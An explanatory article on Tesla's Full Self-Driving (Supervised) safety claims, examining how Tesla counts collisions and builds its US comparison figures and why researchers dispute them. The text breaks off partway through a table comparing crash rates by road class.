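# Tesla's Full Self-Driving safety claims and the public data on crashes and disengagements

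## What is Full Self-Driving, and what would show that it is reliable?

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells to owners of its electric cars. It steers, brakes, accelerates and follows a route on most kinds of road, while a person in the driver's seat watches and remains responsible. Tesla says that cars using FSD crash far less often than cars that people drive themselves. Safety researchers dispute how much the company's figures prove, and Tesla does not publish most of the underlying data. The company is also seeking approval for FSD across the European Union.

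### What the car does and what the driver must do

Eight cameras film the car's surroundings. An onboard computer runs the images through a neural network, a program trained on recordings of human driving, to choose the car's path and speed. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence compiled for European regulators, lists the manoeuvres that FSD attempts: changing lanes, merging onto and exiting highways, handling traffic lights and roundabouts, turning at intersections, and passing pedestrians and cyclists safely. An owner can start FSD while the car is parked and have it park at the destination.

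Tesla's written rules for drivers are strict. In the manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners, "You are driving Model S at all times," and warns them never to depend on the system to decide when to go through an intersection. Owners must watch a video and pass a short quiz before they can use FSD. While they use it, a cabin camera checks that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps looking away gets escalating warnings. If the driver ignores them, FSD shuts off for the rest of the trip, and if the driver still does not take the wheel, the car turns on its warning flashers and slows to a stop. Tesla calls each shutoff for ignored warnings a strikeout and suspends FSD for a week after five.

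### Levels of automation

Engineers classify driving automation with J3016, an SAE International standard that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as FSD, controls both while a human driver supervises throughout. Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to safety without help, though it may work only in certain places or weather, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

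The most important boundary is between Level 2, where the driver watches the road, and Level 3, where the system does. FSD is Level 2. Its software detects and reacts to other cars, pedestrians and signals, but the driver has to notice whatever it misses. Tesla correctly points out that under the standard a level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and does not grade the technology. The Level 2 label is therefore no evidence that FSD drives badly, and an hour of driving without anyone touching the wheel does not make FSD an automated driving system. By choosing Level 2, Tesla has made no commitment about how the car would behave if nobody were watching the road.

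### Autopilot, FSD and Robotaxi

Three Tesla products have separate safety records, and public discussion often runs them together.

Autopilot is the oldest and simplest of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. It combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and Tesla intends it for multi-lane roads with clear markings. Reuters reported in a May 2026 investigation that Tesla had pooled Autopilot with FSD in its safety statistics until November 2025. This made the statistics look better, because drivers use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are much rarer per mile than on city streets. The best-known court verdict against Tesla, for $243 million over a death in Florida, concerned Autopilot.

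Robotaxi is Tesla's ride-hailing service. It shares much of its software with FSD, but in most of its cities it carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and fully driverless rides began there in January 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, lists unsupervised service in six metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida. In a seventh, the San Francisco Bay Area, the cars run on ordinary FSD with a safety driver, so those rides count as supervised driving even though Tesla markets them as Robotaxi. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the unsupervised cars keep to small zones and low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. Their record is therefore evidence about driverless performance only on easier roads, while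 customers' FSD miles come from almost every kind of road but always with a human supervising.

Tesla's mileage announcements add to the confusion. In July 2026 the company's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By late October the figure was nearly 2 million. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not explained whether this total includes supervised rides or testing before paid service began. Until it does, the total is not a sound basis for calculating a driverless crash rate.

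### From 2016 to 2026

Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, years before it had a product that could steer through a city, so early buyers were paying for future software. A group of owners received the first beta, or test version, in 2020 with a warning, quoted by Edmunds at the time, that "it may do the wrong thing at the worst time". In March 2024, Tesla replaced the beta label with "(Supervised)" in version 12.3.3. The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute* describes a certified class action in the US over Tesla's advertising between 2016 and 2024. It also reports that in June 2026 owners found the word "supervised" in old purchase agreements that had not originally contained it.

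Tesla has not released the unsupervised version for customers' cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded in April 2026 that Hardware 3, the computer in roughly four million Teslas, cannot support it. Tesla now aims to release it for cars with newer computers in the second quarter of 2027. Even then, Lambert reports, the first step would be to let owners add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet in the zones where it already operates.

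The supervised product has grown quickly. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*). The word "subscriptions" is misleading because Tesla also counts everyone who bought FSD outright, at prices that reached $15,000, before it ended such sales in February 2026. New customers pay monthly, at $99 in the US. The figure measures how many cars have access to FSD and is weak evidence of how much their owners use it.

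Miles driven are a better measure of use. Owners had driven 8.2 billion miles on FSD by February 2026 and passed 10 billion in May. In November, Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) relayed a Tesla statement that owners worldwide had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres, about 17.1 billion miles, with the company's "assisted driving". If all of that were FSD, owners would have driven around 7 billion miles on it in six months, roughly twice the monthly pace of the spring, while subscriptions rose by only about a third. Tesla may be counting other features as well, so 17 billion is best treated as an upper estimate of FSD miles.

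### Crashes, exposure and interventions

To judge how well such a system drives, one can look at its crashes, its exposure (how much and where it drove), and the interventions people made to correct it, but none of these is much use alone.

A crash count can't be judged without knowing how many miles were driven. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported in February 2026 that cars using FSD in the US and Canada had been in 830 major collisions, which Tesla defines as those that set off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once. Those cars had covered about 4.4 billion miles, so they had one major collision per 5.3 million miles. If they had covered a tenth of that distance, the same 830 collisions would have meant one every 530,000 miles, which is worse than the one per 660,000 miles that Tesla gives for the average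 American driver.

The type of road matters as well as the number of miles. Of the nearly 2 billion FSD miles that Tesla analysed for 2025, a little over 700 million were off the highway. Highway miles are safer for any driver, human or machine, so a system used mostly on highways will have a low overall crash rate even if it is mediocre in town. A fair comparison has to compare crash rates on highways and city streets separately.

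Interventions are useful because they are common. Most owners will never have a major collision with FSD on, but a driver may correct the car several times in a week, and each correction might reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. However, corrections are hard to interpret. A driver who touches the brake may have prevented a collision, or may just dislike the car's choice of lane. FSD also switches itself off for mundane reasons, such as an open door or a dirty camera. A count of these events can measure safety only if the reason for each one is recorded.

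### The car and the driver together

When a person supervises Full Self-Driving, the crash rate reflects the performance of the software and the driver together. In the simplest case, a crash happens when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to catch it, so the crash rate is the rate of dangerous mistakes multiplied by the share that drivers miss.

Suppose that FSD makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would end in a major collision if the driver didn't step in, and that drivers catch 499 out of every 500. The cars will have one major collision every 5 million miles. They will have the same collision rate if the software makes such a mistake only once every million miles but drivers have grown bored and catch just four out of five. Without drivers, the first system would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every million. (These numbers are invented, and they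 ignore crashes that other road users cause.) The crash rate with drivers therefore doesn't reveal a hundredfold difference in how well the software drives. Measuring that difference would also require knowing how often drivers stepped in to prevent a crash.

In its European submission, Tesla argues that FSD's safety comes from the combination of the software, the monitoring of the driver and the driver's ability to take over, and that judging the system on its manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise it. This is a reasonable position for the product Tesla sells today, because owners deciding whether to use FSD as instructed, and everyone else on the road, care about how often cars crash when a driver is supervising the software.

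The same figures cannot support claims about the software alone, but Tesla's executives have used them to make such claims. In July 2025, a month after the Robotaxi launch, its chief financial officer said a car on FSD was ten times safer. Ten traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the premise was flawed because Tesla was comparing one average human driver with another who was using FSD. They added that the second driver can choose when to switch FSD off, and that research finds drivers often do so in complicated traffic.

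The driver's behavior also changes, because people tend to pay less attention to a machine that seldom needs them. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, has urged caution over FSD partly for this reason. Some owners now use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). If drivers' attention falls as fast as the software's mistakes do, the software could improve without making the driver and software together any safer.

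### Roads, weather and software versions

A single reliability figure would still hide differences between driving conditions. In the manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns owners to expect trouble with construction zones, debris, sharp curves at speed, narrow roads with oncoming cars, and unprotected turns (those without a signal to stop cross traffic) when that traffic is fast. It says rain, snow, fog, direct sun and low light "can significantly degrade performance". A system might be excellent on a dry highway at noon and poor on a wet country road at dusk, and the average would mostly reflect the highway. Tesla breaks down its European evidence by road class (highway, arterial, urban collector or local access road), but it acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

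Tesla also updates the software over the air, so a crash rate that covers a year of driving includes some driving on versions that Tesla has since replaced. Two former employees told Reuters that each update made some driving behaviours better and others worse. Screens in their office showed the miles between interventions, and one of them recalled the number going "up and down like the stock market". Different cars also run different software at the same time. Since mid-2026, Tesla has been giving Hardware 3 cars a cut-down build called v14 lite, while newer cars run the full version 14.

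## What does Tesla claim about crashes, and how does it get its figures?

Tesla has published fleet-wide averages of this kind since October 2018 and has changed how it calculates them several times. Those changes explain some of the movement in its claims, from about three million miles per crash to more than seven million and then down to five million.

### The road to "10x safer"

Musk promised the first Autopilot safety report in May 2018, after a series of widely reported Autopilot crashes, some of them fatal. He told investors that the coverage was discouraging owners from using the feature and so endangering them. The report was very short. According to The Verge's *Tesla’s first Autopilot safety report is short on details*, Tesla owners drove 3.34 million miles per "accident or crash-like event" with Autopilot on and 1.92 million with it off, and Tesla compared both figures with a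 national average of one crash per 492,000 miles. Crash-like events were near misses, so counting them should, if anything, have made Tesla's cars look worse. But the company did not answer questions about how it recognised a near miss, so outsiders could not tell what the ratios measured.

Within a few years Tesla had a narrower rule, which InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quoted. Tesla counted every crash in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and it assigned the crash to Autopilot if the system had been on in the five seconds before impact. In January 2023 Tesla revised rates it had already published, saying it had counted some events twice and included others in which no restraint deployed.

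Tesla's quarterly figure for driving with Autopilot on peaked at 7.63 million miles per crash in early 2024. InsideEVs reported that it was 7.44 million a year later, compared with 1.51 million with Autopilot off. The fan site TeslaMagz (2025) listed 6.69 million for the second quarter of 2025 and 6.36 million for the third, compared with a US average of 702,000.

Dividing the figures for the first two quarters of 2025 by that average gives 10.6 and 9.5. This explains why Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said on a July 2025 earnings call that a car on FSD is ten times safer. He gave this as a reason the monthly subscription would sell. Robyn Denholm, who chairs the board, repeated the claim in November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Tesla's crash rates could not support a claim about FSD in particular, because the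 company was still combining Autopilot and FSD data when it calculated them.

### From seven times to nine

At the same November meeting, Musk showed a chart with a more modest claim, "85% less crashes". He also said Tesla almost felt comfortable letting people text at the wheel, and would look closely at the safety statistics over the next month or two before allowing it. Reuters found that Tesla still had not allowed it six months later.

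The 85% came from a new method that excluded Autopilot, which Tesla explained later that month on a new section of its website. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the underlying count for North America: 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles on FSD, or one per 5.1 million miles. Tesla put the US average at one per 699,000 miles. The ratio is 7.3, which Tesla rounds to "7x fewer", a reduction of about 86%. Executives' claims fell from ten times to seven within weeks because Tesla had changed its method, not because the cars had become more dangerous.

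The multiple has since crept up again. The February 2026 figures were 5.3 million miles for FSD and a lower US average of 660,000, a multiple of 8. The newest full figures, from late July, are 5.5 million miles per major collision and 1.6 million per minor one, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla's impact report for 2025 put major collisions with FSD at an eighth of the US average and minor ones at a seventh, according to IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026). By late November the company was advertising "9x fewer major collisions", according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) by the financial blogger Motorhead.

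Motorhead, a harsh critic of the company, also argues that miles per collision have recently fallen in Tesla's own reports. The multiple can still rise, because it also depends on the US average. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the FSD figure improved by about 4% while Tesla's estimate for the average American driver worsened by about 6%, so more than half of the rise from 7.3 to 8 came from the change in the US estimate. At July's figure of 5.5 million miles, a multiple of nine would require a US average of about 610,000 miles.

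### Fewer than whom?

On its product page Tesla first tells readers that cars with FSD engaged have fewer collisions "than those driven without". The next sentence is "FSD (Supervised) keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions". Anyone would take this to mean seven times fewer than Teslas without FSD, and Tesla North did report it that way, as a comparison with "vehicles driven manually". In fact the seven refers to the average US vehicle. Tesla's advantage over its own manually driven cars is much smaller, as the February 2026 figures in Drive Tesla Canada make plain:

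| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | How many times farther FSD goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas on FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| All US vehicles | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8.0 |

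Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, step in briefly while a person drives. The 214 million miles without them come from old Teslas and exclude miles driven in newer Teslas whose owners switch the features off. In its European evidence, Tesla describes the cars without these features as mainly early Model S and Model X cars.

Tesla's engineers sometimes quote the smaller number. On 23 July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, wrote that FSD had gone twice as far between collisions as manual driving, across 12 billion miles (BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* (2026) reproduces the post). Tesla thus described the same system as twice as safe and eight times as safe in the same month, and both claims followed from its data.

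### What counts as a collision

O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, traces Tesla's definition of a major collision to the federal rules on crash recorders. Besides airbags, the definition covers devices such as seat-belt pretensioners, which use a small explosive charge to pull the belt tight. In its impact report for 2020, Tesla said it then counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. It estimated that this included nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more, depending on the forces involved.

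In its European evidence, Tesla identifies minor collisions from "near-deploy" events, in which the module that controls the car's restraints detects an impact but does not deploy them. Tesla does not log these events on its cars without active safety features, so it has no measured rate of minor collisions for its oldest cars.

Both counts include crashes regardless of fault. If another driver rear-ends a Tesla waiting at a red light with FSD on, and a restraint deploys, the crash counts as a major collision for FSD. Tesla wrote in the 2020 report that another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes. Including such crashes is good practice, because a car that brakes abruptly for no reason may cause a rear-end collision without being legally at fault.

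Tesla assigns a crash to FSD if the system was active "at any point within five seconds leading up to a collision event". If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel three seconds before impact, the crash counts against FSD even though it was off when the car hit. The crash would not count if the driver had taken control eight seconds before impact. Tesla reasons that the window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control, and that it also catches cases where FSD disengages by itself just before a crash. A car at 60 mph covers 440 feet in five seconds, which is ample for a last-moment grab at the wheel but may be too short for a longer struggle to recover, and federal reporting rules use a 30-second window.

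### Automatic reporting

When a Tesla detects an impact, it sends the company an alert with a record of what the car was doing at the time. Tesla also receives the miles that each car drives in each mode. Because the data doesn't depend on police or owners' reports, the figures cover the fleet instead of a sample and include crashes that people would never report. However, Tesla warns that patchy mobile coverage or damage to the car's communication equipment can affect what it captures. Two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised this caveat in a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June.

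Automatic reporting also limits what Tesla can count, because an airbag sensor can't detect whether anyone was hurt. When Tesla launched the quarterly reports in 2018, it planned to gather data on serious injuries from its customers. Hawkins reports in *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data* that the company now publishes no injury or death rates. Tesla says that drivers supply this information inconsistently and that health-privacy laws prevent it from obtaining some of it. Instead, it uses airbag deployment as a proxy for severity.

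Tesla updates the figures every quarter, and each update covers the previous twelve months, so successive updates share nine months of data. This overlap makes the figures steadier, but a sharp change after a new software version would take most of a year to show in full.

### Highways and other roads

Tesla also splits the miles and collisions into highway and non-highway. Its advertising calls the second group "off-highway", meaning city streets and country roads. Tesla's software sorts the roads by "map data routing classes, lane count and controlled access infrastructure", according to a passage quoted in *New Tesla FSD safety data* by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2025). Tesla does not state the exact cut-off, so a fast rural road with two lanes each way and occasional side turnings might count as either.

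Splitting the figures by road type helps explain the headline number. In the November 2025 figures, cars on FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision on highways and 2.9 million on other roads. Tesla's US averages were 1.5 million on highways and 505,000 on other roads. Compared on the same type of road, FSD's advantage was 5.9 times on highways and 5.7 times elsewhere, yet Tesla reported about 7 times for all roads together. The overall ratio can exceed both only because a larger share of FSD miles than of the comparison drivers' miles was on highways, where major collisions are less frequent.

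Motorhead calculates that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If this share keeps rising, it will lower FSD's overall miles per collision even if the software gets no worse on any type of road.

### How Tesla builds the US average

No federal agency publishes the number of miles that Americans drive between airbag deployments, so Tesla calculates a substitute. It takes the total miles driven by all vehicles from the Federal Highway Administration and divides that total by an estimate of how many vehicles were in crashes. For that estimate, Tesla considered three datasets from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

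The Crash Report Sampling System covers police-reported crashes of every severity. Tesla thought it too broad, since about 72% of those crashes in 2023 involved only property damage. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System covers only fatal crashes, which is too narrow. Tesla chose the Crash Investigation Sampling System, which samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla considers these the closest in severity to its own major collisions, but many tow-away crashes involve no airbag deployment, and this mismatch is one of researchers' main objections.

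Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles, and nearly 5 million vehicles were in tow-away crashes, or one vehicle for every 660,000 miles. Tesla counts every vehicle involved, not only those towed, so a two-car collision adds two to the total.

The result of that division is the only US average on the page that comes straight from federal data. The two federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's categories, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars. In the November 2025 figures, the overall US rate was one major collision per 699,000 miles. Tesla's non-highway figure was one per 505,000 miles, a rate 1.38 times as high, so manually driven Teslas must have had major collisions about 1.38 times as often per mile off the highway as on all roads combined. Tesla assumes the same ratio holds for all other drivers, including those in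 pickups, vans and twenty-year-old sedans.

Tesla also estimates the US average for minor collisions. Its manually driven cars had about three minor collisions for each major one, so it multiplies the US rate of major collisions by that ratio. This turns 699,000 miles per major collision into 229,000 per minor one. The claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" therefore relies on an estimate rather than an observed rate, and would be wrong if ordinary American cars had a different ratio of minor to major collisions.

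Tesla defends the borrowing by saying that its manually driven fleet is reasonably representative of the country. The fleet has more than three million vehicles across every US state, which cover over 30 billion miles a year, and the Model Y was the second-best-selling non-pickup vehicle in the US in 2023 and 2024. These facts are good evidence that the sample is large, but weaker evidence that Tesla owners drive the same mix of roads, in the same way, as other Americans.

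### Tesla's case for its own comparison

Tesla rests its argument on the comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas, not on the US average. It calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" because the cars belong to one fleet and report through the same telemetry. A crash that fires an airbag is counted the same way whether FSD or a person was driving, and the count doesn't depend on a police report. This avoids most of the difficulties with tow trucks and federal samples.

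Tesla concedes that its US average involves unavoidable assumptions, some of which could raise the figure and others lower it. For example, it notes that, according to NHTSA, 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Those crashes are missing from the federal data, while Tesla's cars report theirs automatically, so the comparison may be unfair to Tesla in this respect. The company says it processed the data as little as possible to avoid adding bias of its own. It concludes that the benefit is "clear and undeniable" from its own fleet's data, and that the national figure "simply reinforces" it.

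Data from the oldest Teslas provide a partial check on the company's US average. In its European evidence, Tesla treats its cars without active safety features as the best stand-in for the average vehicle on the road, because the average North American vehicle is 12.6 years old and typically lacks such features too. These Teslas went 855,000 miles per major collision, against 660,000 for the US as a whole. The two figures are calculated quite differently but are within about 30% of each other, which suggests that Tesla's US average is at least of the right order of magnitude.

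Tesla is right that the comparison within its fleet is the better one. It removes the differences in how crashes are recorded and most of the differences between vehicles. It does not account for who was driving, where, or in what conditions, and Tesla tells European regulators that its comparisons there are "observational associations" and not causal estimates. But if this comparison is the most valid, so are its figures, which were about 2.4 in February 2026 and 2.5 in July. Tesla's advertising instead leads with figures of seven, eight or nine, from the comparison that Tesla considers secondary.

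### 32,000 lives a year

Tesla's most ambitious use of these figures is its estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the US. Researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumes FSD-equipped Teslas have replaced every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

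Rough arithmetic gives a similar result. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and cutting that to a seventh would save around 34,000 of them. But the sevenfold ratio comes from airbag deployments, and applying it to deaths assumes that FSD prevents the same proportion of fatal crashes as of moderate ones. Tesla publishes no fatality rate that could test this. The ratio also includes the benefit of newer cars with automatic braking, much of which Americans would get from new cars of any make. The ratio of 2.4 from Tesla's own fleet would give about 23,000 lives saved, but this assumes that a country where everyone already drove a modern Tesla would have as many deaths as today, when it would have fewer. The 32,000 figure is best read as an illustration of what a sevenfold improvement would mean, not as evidence that FSD delivers one.

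### The California ruling

In December 2025, a month after the new safety figures came out, an administrative law judge in California ruled that Tesla's marketing was deceptive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, had accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The two senators cite the ruling in the letter from Senator Markey's office when they call FSD's name misleading.

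Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state, but the department first gave it time to correct its marketing. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping the Autopilot name from its marketing, according to Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that version 14.3 of the software, which Tesla began sending to cars in spring 2026, also changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" on the car's screen. The new name is hardly more cautious, since a person must supervise the system.

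The case was about names and descriptions, and the judge did not rule on the crash statistics. When Reuters asked NHTSA about them in 2026, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment, and as of late May it had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

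## Do Tesla's American figures show that FSD prevents crashes?

Traffic-safety researchers have examined Tesla's crash statistics closely, and most of their objections concern the comparison with the average American vehicle. In the February 2026 figures, which appear side by side in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*, cars on FSD went eight times as far between major collisions as that average. The eight is the product of three smaller multiples:

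- Teslas on FSD went 2.4 times as far as manually driven Teslas with active safety features.
- Those Teslas went 2.5 times as far as old Teslas without the features.
- The old Teslas went 1.3 times as far as the average American vehicle.

Only the 2.4 figure can be evidence about FSD, because people are driving the cars on both sides of the second and third comparisons. The larger multiples in Tesla's advertising also depend on how Tesla counts other drivers' crashes.

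### Airbag crashes and tow-away crashes

Tesla counts a crash of its own cars as a major collision only if an airbag or other restraint deploys, but its American average comes from crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. If one car rear-ends another at low speed and is towed with a broken radiator, both cars enter the American total even if no restraint deploys in either. The same crash between two Teslas would add nothing to Tesla's count of major collisions.

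Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only crashes in which airbags deployed, which the federal data Tesla uses also record. Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it.

Benedetti corrected Tesla's older figures, which pooled FSD with Autopilot. If a similar correction applies to the February 2026 figure, it falls from eight times to roughly two and a half times. The average American vehicle would then go about two million miles between airbag deployments, nearly the 2.2 million miles Tesla reports for its own manually driven cars with active safety features.

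A separate source also suggests that airbag crashes are much rarer than one per 660,000 miles. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) tabulates crashes from a study that recorded 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Its age-weighted rate is 27 airbag deployments per 100 million miles, or one per 3.7 million miles. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only nine or ten crashes.

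The correction doesn't explain why Tesla's oldest cars went 855,000 miles per major collision, which is close to Tesla's American average but less than half of two million. Perhaps those cars crash unusually often, or their restraints fire more readily. Tesla also counts crashes in which seat-belt pretensioners fire without an airbag, so even Benedetti's comparison may be slightly unfair to the company.

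Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it has pointed out elsewhere that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If police also missed 32% of airbag crashes, Benedetti's threefold advantage would rise to about 4.4-fold. They probably miss a much smaller share, because a car is hard to drive home after its airbags deploy. Under-reporting is a fair point in Tesla's favour, but it does not justify using the tow-away count when the same data included an airbag count.

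### New cars and old cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. In the years between, almost all carmakers added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Koopman told Reuters that the comparison is like boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. He would rather compare FSD with a current rival such as GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free system for highways.

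The size of the age effect depends on the kind of crash. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites American studies in which automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane cut the relevant crashes by only 7% to 12%. Emergency braking has a smaller effect on insurance claims for all the damage that drivers do to other people's property, which were 8% lower for one Nissan model and 13% lower for a group of BMWs. A study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurers' records, found that the benefits also grow as carmakers update and combine the features (summarised in Claims Journal's *HLDI*, 2026).

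These results make the gap between Tesla's two groups of manually driven cars look suspiciously large. Cars with active safety features have about 60% fewer major collisions per mile than cars without them. Insurance claims include many parking-lot dents, so the features may well prevent a larger share of serious crashes than of claims. But the two groups also differ in how old the cars are, who drives them and where. If those differences account for much of the 60%, comparisons within Tesla's fleet can produce a large gap that the technology did not cause.

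Tesla's figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features avoids most of this problem. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a technical paper on driving with neural networks, suggests these Teslas as a more appropriate baseline.

### Crashes missing from Tesla's count

Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than Tesla's five-second window to respond to an unexpected danger, so a longer window, such as NHTSA's 30 seconds, would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many more there would be.

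In Tesla's February figures, FSD had 830 major collisions in 4.4 billion miles. At the rate of manually driven Teslas with active safety features, it would have had about 2,020. FSD's advantage would disappear if roughly 1,200 of the crashes that Tesla counts as manual belonged to FSD. That is about 7% of the roughly 16,000 crashes in the manual group, which seems far too many for the window alone to explain. A smaller error could still distort the comparison, because moving 100 crashes from the manual group to FSD would raise FSD's rate by 12% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%.

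A 30-second window, by contrast, can include crashes that FSD did not cause. A driver who switches FSD off at a highway exit and hits a parked car 25 seconds later may have made a mistake that had nothing to do with the software. The longer window suits an agency looking for possible defects, because the agency can examine each case afterwards. Tesla could publish crash rates for windows of five, 10 and 30 seconds so readers can see how much they differ.

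Tesla's figures may omit some of the worst crashes, because a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because of catastrophic damage. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that gaps in telemetry left Tesla unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. The agency also noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

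The gap probably has little effect on the count of major collisions but could make a count of deaths unreliable. At the national death rate, 4.4 billion miles of driving would result in around 53 deaths. Even if Tesla's telemetry missed half of the crashes that caused them, the missing crashes would add only about 3% to the 830 major collisions. But Tesla's estimate of 32,000 lives saved a year concerns deaths, and its telemetry is least dependable for fatal crashes.

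Lost reports affect manual driving too, so some of the error cancels out when Tesla compares its cars with each other. It would not cancel fully if FSD's crashes tended to happen at higher speeds, as they may when more of its miles are on highways. In the letter from Senator Markey's office, the two senators asked NHTSA to say by 6 July 2026 whether it had evaluated either the five-second window or the missing telemetry.

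### How the mix of roads creates an advantage

In the American and Canadian data for January to October 2025 that Tesla gave European regulators, highways made up 63.07% of FSD miles but 45.66% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That difference would make FSD look safer even if it had no effect on crashes.

To see how, suppose FSD and human drivers are equally good. On highways both have one major collision per 1.5 million miles, and on other roads both have one per 505,000 miles. (These are Tesla's American averages from November 2025.) The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of miles on each kind of road:

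| | Share of miles on highways | Share on other roads | Collisions per million miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD | 63.07% | 36.93% | 1.15 | 868,000 |
| Manual driving | 45.66% | 54.34% | 1.38 | 724,000 |

Cars using FSD appear to crash about 17% less per mile only because of where the miles were driven, since this example assumes that FSD doesn't change the crash rate on any road.

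The effect grows with the difference in danger between roads. If both groups had the same crash rate on each type of road as Tesla's manually driven cars (highways, arterials, urban collectors and local streets), FSD's mix of roads alone would make its overall crash rate 22% lower.

Tesla's unclear distinction between highways and other roads could also greatly affect the comparison. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways with ordinary junctions had 6.5 times the death rate of the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll motorway. If FSD's "highway" miles were mostly on motorways while manual miles included more of the dangerous state routes, the comparison would be unfair even with highways separated from other roads. Tesla's European submission defines highways more clearly, as fast roads with limited access, typically divided by medians.

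### Teslas on FSD against Teslas driven by hand

The comparison that Tesla prefers, within its own fleet, is much harder to dismiss. In its submission to European regulators, the company also separates four classes of road. These are its American and Canadian figures for major collisions, again from January to October 2025:

| Road class | FSD collisions | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | FSD's rate is lower by | 95% confidence interval |
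|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% | 34–54% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% | 55–78% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% | 41–57% |
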